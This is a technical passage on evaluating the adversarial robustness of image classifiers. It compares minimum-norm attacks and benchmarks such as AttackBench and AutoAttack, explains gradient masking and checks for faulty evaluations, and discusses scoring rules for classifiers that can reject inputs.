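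*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, introduces the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the classifier already puts in a wrong class, such as the nearest test image with a different label, rather than from the original. The attack bisects the line between the two images to find the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original. At each step it treats the boundary as locally flat and computes the move that most reduces the distance to the original, subject to the pixel limits and a maximum step length. It starts away from the original because gradients are usually most informative near the boundary, whereas around a clean image they may be close to zero or misleading.

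The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack also stays close to the boundary. At each step, it approximates the classifier as linear, which makes the nearest boundary point easy to compute, and moves to that point. This requires gradients for every output class, so each step takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends DDN to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the current radius, while FMN also allows smaller perturbations. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, FMN uses the margin between logits as its loss. Until it finds an error, it estimates the radius by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. On the two-pixel classifier, where the margin is 0.5 and the gradient has length 5, this gives the right answer, 0.1, at the first step. On a deep network the estimate is only approximate.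 After the first success, the attack multiplies the radius by 1 − γ when the current image is misclassified and by 1 + γ when it is not. γ shrinks over the run, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary in ever smaller steps.

For ℓ0, the σ-zero attack replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation, Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can minimise this sum directly, and the attack sets very small changes to zero as it goes. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack must rerun the full ℓ2 attack each time it removes a pixel.

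Pintor and colleagues compared five ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, tuning each attack's settings separately for every image. The table gives the median distance after 1,000 forward passes, with the number of passes needed to get within 10% of that distance in brackets. The robust networks were made by adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the network during training and trains it on the resulting images.

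| Attack | Ordinary MNIST network | Robust MNIST network | Robust CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 (110) | 4.22 (799) | 0.67 (67) |
| DDN | 1.46 (12) | 1.71 (136) | 0.64 (13) |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1.43 (20) | 1.34 (24) | 0.63 (22) |
| FAB | 1.45 (14) | 1.36 (60) | 0.66 (18) |
| FMN | 1.41 (16) | 1.23 (94) | 0.61 (28) |

On two of the three networks, the newer attacks are much faster but find only slightly smaller perturbations. On the robust MNIST network, however, a tester who relied on Carlini–Wagner would have estimated the median distance at more than three times what FMN found. The limit of 1,000 passes puts Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage, since its designers ran it for up to 200,000 iterations. Still, Brendel and colleagues found a similar gap on a robust MNIST network after trying up to 96 settings of Carlini–Wagner, which gave a median of 3.24, compared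 with 1.15 for their own attack.

The computation required has since fallen further. SuperDeepFool, proposed by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, takes DeepFool's steps to the boundary and then corrects the perturbation so that it is perpendicular to the boundary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it reached a median distance of 0.09 with 25 gradient computations per image, while Carlini–Wagner reached 0.12 with 90,000.

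### Scoring attacks against the best known result

All these comparisons come from people who were presenting a new attack, and each used different networks, budgets and settings. *AttackBench* gives every implementation the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes and scores it by what it calls optimality:

optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the curve built from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Both areas are measured from ε = 0 to ε₀, the smallest ε at which the second curve reaches zero. An attack that found no adversarial examples would leave an area of ρ(0)·ε₀, so the score ranges from 0 for such an attack to 1 for one that matches the best result on every image.

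The two lists of ten distances show the calculation. The best list ends at 1.00, so ε₀ = 1. The area under a curve up to ε₀ equals the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. This average is 0.425 for the single attack and 0.380 for the best list. With a clean accuracy of 0.9, the single attack's optimality is (0.9 − 0.425) / (0.9 − 0.380) = 0.91.

In this example, the attack's failure on the tenth image does not lower its score, because a failure counts the same as a distance of ε₀ and the best distance for that image was also ε₀. The score should therefore be reported with the success rate. It also depends on which attacks are tested. If all of them miss the same nearby errors, the best of them may still score close to 1.

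On average over five CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero came first for ℓ0 with 98.4%, ahead of FMN at 85.3%. DDN and the bounded attack APGD tied for ℓ2 at 92.9%, and a version of APGD led for ℓ∞ with 97.6%. Nearly all of the leading attacks set their step size independently of the gradient's size, and all of the first-place attacks vary their step size. The benchmark's team includes designers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN, so the rankings call for some caution, although the code is public and the distances are easy to check.

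The table compares Carlini–Wagner with the other ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 by their scores on individual networks. It includes the best and worst of five Carlini–Wagner implementations.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner, best | Carlini–Wagner, worst | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% | 65.3% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 95.5% | 68.8% | 98.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 95.2% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
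| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0% | 58.0% | 95.8% |
| Certified defence | 60.3% | 44.0% | 88.7% |

On three of the five networks, a good implementation of Carlini–Wagner comes within about three points of the best attack. It does far worse on the certified defence, which has a proof of robustness within some radius, and on the network that obscures its gradients. Newer attacks also do badly on some networks. On the one with obscured gradients, the original implementation of FAB scored 1.4% because the adversarial examples it found were so far from the original images, even though it eventually fooled the network on 93.6% of them.

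The ℓ∞ version of Carlini–Wagner is among the five worst attacks for that norm, with an optimality of 62.5%. These scores are for a shortened attack, because *AttackBench* had to cut the attack's default number of steps to fit the budget. Some entries also look wrong. One implementation of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended network, so it cannot have searched for adversarial examples, yet its listed optimality is 66.2%.

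### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the attack frontier

Most published robustness figures come from a different procedure. AutoAttack runs a fixed sequence of four attacks at a single ε. The first two are versions of APGD, a bounded attack that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a margin between logits, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth is Square, which tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their robustness under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 it uses ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

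AutoAttack was designed partly to have no settings that a tester could get wrong. The drawback, Scionis and colleagues argue, is that a tester can't tell how close its answer is to the best available one, or use more computation to get a tighter answer. In July 2026 they proposed an alternative made of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool includes FMN, DDN, σ-zero, ALMA and a minimum-norm version of APGD, but not Carlini–Wagner. A greedy algorithm builds an ensemble from the pool by repeatedly adding whatever raises average optimality most per extra query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

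DDN tied for first among individual attacks under ℓ2 in *AttackBench*, but it appears in none of the ℓ2 ensembles, presumably because the attacks already chosen find the same errors.

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The table shows the number of these 13 defences on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first by optimality over the whole curve and then by robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε.

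| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual ε, 12,000 queries | Mean robust accuracy at usual ε, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble's strongest result is under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network at ε = 3, AutoAttack measured robust accuracy at 20.3%, and the ensemble lowered that to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences in the study were trained for, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the usual ε and often used fewer queries. It used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image across the 13 defences, because the first attack is enough to break fragile networks and only robust ones need all four.

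The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles in two ways. AutoAttack produces no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. They also measured optimality against a frontier made from the same pool of attacks that supplied the ensembles. They acknowledge that this pool can't fairly test a defence that obscures its gradients, because it contains only gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack at least includes Square, which doesn't use gradients.

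### How rankings depend on ε

The choice of ε can decide which of two defences looks better. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack over a range of ε and found that under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable, because at very small ε the ranking matches that of clean accuracy. But the robust accuracy curves also cross beyond the usual value of ε. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against three norms at once has a robust accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 71.1% for a network trained for ℓ∞ alone, but the order reverses at larger distances. Under ℓ∞ they found only one such crossing.

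The Defense Optimality Index ranks defences without requiring a choice of ε. It divides the area under a defence's curve by the area under the defence frontier, which is the curve obtained by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any defence achieves. Under ℓ2, the network trained against three norms scores 60.4% and the ℓ∞-trained one 59.5%, although the two are 12 points apart at ε = 0.5.

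The index does not require a choice of ε, but deciding which perturbation sizes matter still takes judgement. It weights all distances up to the end of the frontier equally, including those at which a person would notice the change, so a defence can gain credit for robustness that nobody needs. The choice of norm matters even more, since the CIFAR-10 defence that ranks first under ℓ∞ ranks sixteenth of twenty under ℓ2.

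Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a defence by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), ranks last under all four norms. At the usual ε, its robust accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is 0.0%. Stutz, Hein and Schiele designed it to reject inputs on which its confidence is low, but AutoAttack and the ensembles score only the label with the highest logit. The 0.0% is therefore correct for the classifier without its rejection rule.

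## What an unbounded attack reveals about a faulty evaluation

When a bounded attack finds no error within ε, either the classifier is robust there or the attack is too weak. An attack with no distance limit can search all possible images, and some of them must produce errors, so if it finds none, it is too weak. Testers can therefore check an attack by running it without a bound before they trust its results at a fixed ε.

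### How a defence masks its gradients

Such failures are often caused by gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look robust, as they did with defensive distillation. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a simple way to produce it. The defender inserts a staircase function that rounds every pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255. The change is barely visible, but the function is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

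Suppose the designer of the two-pixel classifier adds this staircase in front of it. The picture (0.43, 0.41) still gets the label "dark", so an error exists only 0.11 from the original (0.5, 0.5). But the Carlini–Wagner attack has no gradient to follow towards that error. The distance term keeps the picture at the original, and raising the constant c doesn't help, because c multiplies a gradient of zero. The attack would therefore fail even with no limit on distance.

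The attacker can fix this by running the staircase normally when computing the label but treating it as the identity function when computing the gradient, which then points towards the boundary again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). They examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

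### The 100% test and its companion signs

Athalye and colleagues state that any classifier should have 0% robustness when distortion is unlimited. If an unbounded attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, the tester should improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

Two arguments support the claim that an unbounded attack should always succeed. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, points out that an unlimited attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which leaves nothing to classify. However, the classifier will still give the all-grey picture some label, and for originals of that class the label is not an error. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, argue more convincingly that the allowed pictures include examples of every class, so the attacker can turn the original into an example of a different class.

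Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of masked gradients:

- A larger ε does not increase the attack's success.
- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling within the ball, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.

If an attack succeeds less often as ε grows, the evaluation is faulty, because the attack has missed errors it could have found. Every image within 0.1 of the original is also within 0.2 of it, so the true share of images with an error can't fall as ε grows. Gomes measured such a case on a CIFAR-10 network trained against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16/255. Under that same one-step attack, accuracy rose from 77.0% at ε = 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255, both above the network's clean accuracy of 71.0%.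 An iterative attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% at both values of ε.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a sign of a faulty evaluation, because a black-box attack should not be stronger than a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues' attack then reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves by itself.

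### Defences that the test exposed

Defense-GAN uses many steps of gradient descent to find the closest picture to each input that a trained generator can produce, then classifies that picture instead. Its designers attacked it by computing gradients back through all those steps. Even with no limit on distance, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 30% of inputs for the most vulnerable version and under 5% for the strongest. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the long chain of steps had broken the gradients. Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partially, with an attack that bypassed those steps and lowered accuracy to 55% on MNIST using small perturbations.

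Gomes ran an unbounded iterative attack on eleven published CIFAR-10 defences. It reduced the accuracy of ten to 0%, but the eleventh, a training method called Adversarial Interpolation, kept 4.0%. That may be only eight images, since nearly all of Gomes's figures are multiples of half a percent, which suggests a test set of about 200. But other measurements also indicate that the attack worked poorly on this defence. At ε = 8/255, the same attack left it with 73.5% accuracy and AutoAttack left it with 39.0%, so a tester who used only the iterative attack would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 34 points.

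An unbounded attack can also fail because it takes too few steps, even when gradients aren't masked. Pintor and colleagues re-examined an ensemble of networks with a reported robust accuracy of 48% after ten attack steps of 0.003 each. Without a limit on ε, the attack failed on three of ten images. Ten such steps can't move any pixel by more than 0.03, so if the unlimited run kept those settings, removing the limit made almost no difference. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

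### Why passing the test is not enough

An attack that succeeds at a great distance may still miss errors close to the original image. Gradients can be useless near the image and informative further out. An unbounded attack can move past the region where they are useless, but a bounded one has to search inside it. The network on which accuracy rose with ε passes the 100% test, since the unbounded iterative attack brought its accuracy to 0%. Feature Scatter, another of Gomes's eleven defences, also passes, although at ε = 8/255 the iterative attack left it with 67.5% accuracy and AutoAttack left it with 39.0%.

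A more recent example is the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which feeds noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions to one network and combines the answers from several layers. An unbounded attack that started from a blank picture and targeted "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were sound. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking within ε = 8/255. They attacked a copy that combined the layers by a plain average, applied EoT, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9%. One version of their attack started with a radius of 3ε and shrank it to ε during the run, because promising directions are easier to find in a larger ball.

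The attack was also faulty at first. An early version of the evaluation ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, so the total could be several times the limit. One of the defence's designers found the mistake, and a corrected version followed in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program, which is a good way to apply an evaluator's cut-off.

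Even all five signs together can miss masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied a defence that adds trained noise to a network's weights. The defence's original evaluation had shown none of the signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with ε = 4/255, the noise seemed to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. Under an attack that averaged the gradient over 25 draws, robust accuracy was 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their signs might not cover every case, but later papers treated the absence of the signs as proof that there was no masking.

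The tester needs a check inside ε. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) plant an error that the attack should find. For each test image, they keep the whole network except its last layer. They draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε and others on its surface, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. This makes every sampled surface point an adversarial example within ε, and the attack from the original evaluation has to find one. They also run a purely random search to check whether the task is too easy.

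The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check, which required the attack to succeed on 95% of images. In one of them, the attack found the planted error only 4% of the time because a setting in the code made the network behave differently during the attack. After the repair, that defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to at most 1%. The evaluation code for Ensemble Everything Everywhere scored 60% on the check. Passing is again only a necessary condition for a sound evaluation, since two faulty ones passed.

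### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the search for faults into six automatic checks, one of which is the 100% test:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many random draws |
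| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the defence, but not the defence itself | Include every component in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

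Silent success affected the standard iterative attack in four widely used software libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 follow-up to *AttackBench*, explains that *AttackBench* avoids this problem by recording the best perturbation found during a run. RobustBench automatically checks for one of the older signs of a faulty evaluation, flagging a defence if the black-box Square attack does better than gradient-based attacks. The gradient-based ensembles from *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still need checks of this kind.

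The unconstrained check can also give false alarms. Pintor and colleagues applied two versions of APGD to six published robust classifiers and called all six evaluations unreliable because the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each classifier. But Gomes tested three of the same defences with a different unbounded attack and reduced robust accuracy to 0% each time. AutoAttack's figures for those three at ε = 8/255, between 54.5% and 57.0%, are within eight points of APGD's. The alarm for these three defences probably came from the way APGD ran without a limit. The alarm was better founded for confidence-calibrated adversarial training. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and robust accuracy seemed to be 90%, compared with AutoAttack's 0.0% when the rejection rule is left out.

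### What the test means when the classifier may reject

For a classifier that can reject, an attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the altered image and labels it wrongly. Athalye and colleagues and Pintor and colleagues applied the 100% test to such classifiers without saying when it is valid for them. The condition can be worked out from the definitions, but the reasoning below is not a published result.

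Suppose the original is "light", and the classifier accepts at least one picture z and labels it "dark". An attacker with no limit on distance can submit z, so an attack that finds no accepted picture with a label other than "light" has failed. If the classifier accepts at least one picture under each of two labels, the same holds for every original, because at least one of those labels differs from the original's. Any useful classifier meets this condition on its clean test images. A classifier that rejected everything would not, and a success rate of 0% against it would be correct. Gomes's all-grey picture no longer works as a justification, because a rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs may well reject it.

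Reaching z shows that the attack can find an accepted region, but the success rate does not measure useful robustness. If z is a genuine picture of something dark, then "dark" is its correct label, just as "gibbon" was for the panda changed into a gibbon.

This test has exposed faulty attacks on several classifiers with detectors. One detector used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a score based on an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Its designers added a penalty for a high LID score to the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported that this unbounded attack had 0% success. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was stuck. The gradient pulled the image towards its current neighbours, which might not be its neighbours after it moved. They then made high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.015, these examples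 reduced accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them.

Deep Neural Rejection adds a rejection class to the network's outputs. Pintor and colleagues found that the attack used in the defense's original evaluation could get trapped in that class, and that it failed on all ten images even with no limit on the perturbation size ε. When they ran the attack for more steps and used a loss that steered it away from rejection, robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

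### How a larger ε can lower an attack's success

An oblivious attack, which takes no account of the rejection rule, can succeed less often at a larger ε even if its gradients are perfect. The two-pixel classifier shows how. Suppose it has one "light" training picture, (0.8, 0.5), and one "dark" one, (0.9, 0), and rejects any input more than 0.45 from both under ℓ2. The bounded ℓ∞ attack still lowers both pixels by the full ε:

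| ε | Picture returned | Label before rejection | Distance from nearest training picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.45, 0.45) | light | 0.35 | correct answer |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.4) | dark | 0.41 | successful attack |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.3) | dark | 0.54 | rejected |
| no limit | (0, 0) | dark | 0.90 | rejected |

The ball of radius 0.2 contains (0.4, 0.4), so the error found at ε = 0.1 is still available, but the attack overshoots it and ends in the rejected region. A tester who ran only ε = 0.2 would overestimate the classifier's robustness. At a minimum, the tester can run several radii and count any success at a smaller ε as a success at every larger one. This keeps the measured success rate from falling as ε grows, but it can still miss errors that no run found.

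### Starting from an accepted picture

A better remedy is to start from an image that the classifier accepts and assigns to another class, then move towards the original while keeping the image accepted and misclassified. The parts of this method already exist. Pintor and colleagues note that an attack may start from a sample of the target class, as boundary-following attacks such as Brendel–Bethge do. Zimmermann and colleagues broke one detector by matching the image's internal features to those of a clean sample, which lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The combination described next is again this report's own reasoning.

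On the two-pixel classifier, the attack starts at (0.9, 0). It searches by bisection along the straight line to the original and stops at (0.75, 0.19), the last point still classified as "dark", which is 0.40 from the original. It then follows the decision boundary to (0.44, 0.42), which is 0.10 from the original. Every point on the way is within 0.45 of a training picture, so the classifier never rejects. The attack finds the same nearest error as before the rejection rule was added, so the rule gives no protection here.

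The region of inputs that the classifier accepts may have gaps between the starting picture and the original. The attack may then stop at the edge of a gap, far from the original, even though a nearer error exists on the other side. Trying several starting pictures makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

An attack that starts this way also passes the 100% test before it takes its first step, because its starting point already counts as a success. The test therefore can't show whether the attack searches well. Checking that requires a planted error, and Zimmermann and colleagues adapted their planted-error test to detectors. In the regular version, the detector accepts all the planted errors. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck, so in a second, inverted version the attack must find planted errors that the detector *rejects*. The original attack on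 the detector they later broke found the planted errors on 26% of images in the regular version and 63% in the inverted one. Their feature-matching attack scored 99%.

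## How robustness is counted when a classifier may reject

An attack on a classifier that can reject inputs ends in an accepted wrong label, an accepted correct label or a rejection. Testers agree that an accepted wrong label is an error but differ on how to count a rejection, and this choice can change a classifier's score by tens of percentage points.

In a hypothetical test of 100 images, a classifier mislabels or rejects 10 before anyone has altered them. For 35 of the other 90, an adaptive attacker, who knows the rejection rule, can find an input within ε of the original that the classifier accepts and mislabels. For another 40, the attacker can cause a rejection but not an accepted error. For the remaining 15, the classifier accepts and correctly labels every input within ε. An oblivious attacker, who doesn't know the rejection rule, finds only 10 of the 35 accepted errors.

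| Treatment of rejected perturbed images | Attack | Images without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Adaptive | 15% |
| No error | Adaptive | 55% |
| No error | Oblivious | 80% |

Both 15% and 55% are correct for this classifier, under different scoring rules. The 80% figure is wrong under either rule, because the attack missed 25 accepted errors. If one paper reports 80% and another reports 15%, 40 points of the gap come from the scoring and 25 from the weak attack.

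### Two definitions of robust error

Let f(x) be the classifier's output, which is either a class or ⊥, and let y be the correct label. The stricter score counts every rejection as an error:

R_ε(f) = share of images for which f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x.

Robust accuracy, as used so far, is 1 − R_ε(f), which is 15% in the example. The more lenient score is robust error with rejection:

R_ε^rej(f) = share of images for which f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x′ within ε of x.

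Rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error here, but rejecting a clean one does. Tramèr (2022) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that without this second condition, a classifier that rejects everything would score perfectly.

The condition still leaves a loophole for a classifier that rejects every altered picture. If each clean picture carried a digital signature, the classifier could reject any picture whose signature didn't match. Its robust accuracy with rejection would then equal its clean accuracy at every ε, but its robust accuracy would be 0% as soon as ε allowed any change. This might suit a bank that checks scanned documents for tampering, but a photo service that recompresses its users' pictures would reject all of them.

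### Putting a price on rejection

Chen and colleagues object that R_ε^rej attaches no cost to rejecting an image with an invisible change. They add a parameter α between 0 and 1, and count rejections as errors only within αε of the original:

The robust error R_ε^rej(f, α) is the share of images x on which the classifier f fails in at least one of two ways. The first is that f rejects or misclassifies some input x′ within distance αε of x, so f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. The second is that f accepts and misclassifies some input x″ within distance ε of x, so f(x″) is neither y nor the rejection output ⊥.

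At α = 0 this is robust error with rejection, and at α = 1 it is the stricter score. In between, it depends on how close the nearest rejected input is. Suppose that, of the 40 images on which the attacker can force only a rejection, 20 have their nearest rejected input at distance 0.1ε and the other 20 at 0.6ε. The accuracy is then 55% for α below 0.1, 35% from 0.1 up to 0.6, and 15% from 0.6 onwards. A classifier that never rejects has the same accuracy at every α.

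The tester needs two attacks, one to find accepted errors within ε and one to find rejections within αε. Chen and colleagues ran bounded attacks at ten values of α. The definition implies that two minimum-norm searches per image would also give the whole curve over α, one for the nearest accepted error and one for the nearest rejected input. A weak search for either errors or rejections inflates the score. Three attacks that searched for rejections within 0.3 on one MNIST defence gave robust accuracies of 65.8%, 50.9% and 12.3%.

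To reduce the curve to one number, Chen and colleagues define the total robust loss. For each image, the attacker picks the input within ε that costs the classifier most. An accepted error costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and a rejection at distance r from the original costs ℓ(r). They use two forms of ℓ:

- step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise;
- ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

The total robust loss is the average loss over all images. With the step cost, it is the height of the error curve at α₀. With the ramp cost and t = 1, it is the area under the error curve. A larger t gives more weight to rejections of inputs close to the original image.

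An older approach, which goes back to Chow, assigns every rejection the same cost. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, apply it to the worst input in the norm ball, with a rejection cost c between 0 and ½. In their two-class setting, a cost of 0 would let the classifier reject everything without penalty, and at ½ or more, rejecting would be no better than guessing at random, which is wrong half the time. They also note that the oblivious attack is weaker.

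For the 100 images, with the first ten counted as full errors, the losses are:

| Cost of a rejection | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.656 + 0.20 × 0.026 | 0.59 |
| Fixed, c = 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.2 | 0.53 |

*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) splits the fixed-cost loss into two worst cases. With a rejection cost of d, an image adds 1 − d if the attacker can force an accepted error, and d if the attacker can force anything other than an accepted correct label. Both terms apply when the attacker can force an accepted error, so the loss is 1, and it is d when the attacker can force only a rejection. The total is therefore the same as with a single worst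 case. The paper proves that no convex training loss is calibrated to this target for linear two-class classifiers, so minimising such a loss need not minimise the target.

The choice of rejection cost can change which defence has the lower loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Chen and colleagues compared their own rule, which rejects inputs close to the decision boundary, with a plain confidence threshold, both on adversarially trained networks. With a step cost at α₀ = 0, their rule has the lower loss, 0.039 against 0.084. With a ramp cost and t = 1, the threshold has the lower loss, 0.117 against 0.295, but with t = 4 their rule does better again. Their main results use t = 2 and t = 4 and step costs up to α₀ = 0.1. At t = 4, a rejection halfway to ε has a cost of only 0.06, so most of these settings suit a rule that rejects mainly at larger distances.

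### Detector scores

Many papers treat the rejection rule as a separate detector and report how well it tells adversarial examples from clean images. In Tramèr's usage, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. Other papers swap the labels. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) fixes a true-positive rate of 99%, where the positives are correctly classified clean images, so the rule rejects at most 1% of them.

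Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and plotting all the pairs gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a random clean image gets a higher acceptance score than a random adversarial example. Two detectors with the same AUC can behave completely differently at the threshold in use:

- Detector A gives 90% of adversarial examples a lower score than any clean image, and the other 10% a higher score than any clean image.
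- Detector B gives 10% of clean images a lower score than any adversarial example, and the other 90% a higher score than any adversarial example.

A and B both have an AUC of 0.9. If the designer allows a false rejection rate of 5%, A catches 90% of the adversarial examples and B catches none.

The AUC also leaves out the classifier's mistakes on clean images. It is computed by varying the threshold on one fixed set of adversarial examples, whereas an adaptive attacker would make new ones for each threshold. Tramèr excluded defences that reported only an AUC, because an AUC gives no useful bound on robust error.

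Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, report both an AUC and an accuracy at a set threshold, and rejection rules with very different AUCs can have similar accuracy. They tested several rules on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network attacked at ε = 8/255. A rule based on local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUC of 0.660 and an accuracy of 54.9% on the images it accepted. A rule that fits Gaussian distributions had an AUC of 0.461, which is worse than chance, and an accuracy of 52.7% on the images it accepted.

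A pair of error rates at one threshold is more useful. An image counts towards robust error with rejection if the classifier mislabels it when clean, if the detector rejects it when clean, or if the detector accepts a wrongly labelled perturbed version. Adding the three rates gives Tramèr's bound:

R_ε^rej(f) ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

He applies it to a CIFAR-10 detector with a clean error of 5%, an FNR of at most 19% and an FPR of at most 20%, for ℓ2 perturbations up to 4. These sum to at most 44%, which implies a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56%. The bound is pessimistic because it can count an image twice, for example when the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. Accepting an adversarial example may also be harmless, because the classifier may still label it correctly. Pang and colleagues note that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly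 label more than half of adversarial inputs, and argue that a rule should reject the inputs that the classifier would mislabel, whether or not they have been altered.

The bound holds only if the FNR comes from the strongest possible attack. Most of the detectors Tramèr examined had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Even an adaptive test can be far too weak. In one such test, the MNIST version of the same detector had an FNR of at most 5% for ℓ2 perturbations up to 8.9, which implied a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 74%. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. The attacker could usually have submitted a genuine picture of a different digit, which the detector should accept.

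### Accuracy over accepted inputs

Some evaluations drop the rejected inputs and compute accuracy on the rest. This is the natural measure for a user who sees only the classifier's answers, but it doesn't show how many inputs the classifier answers.

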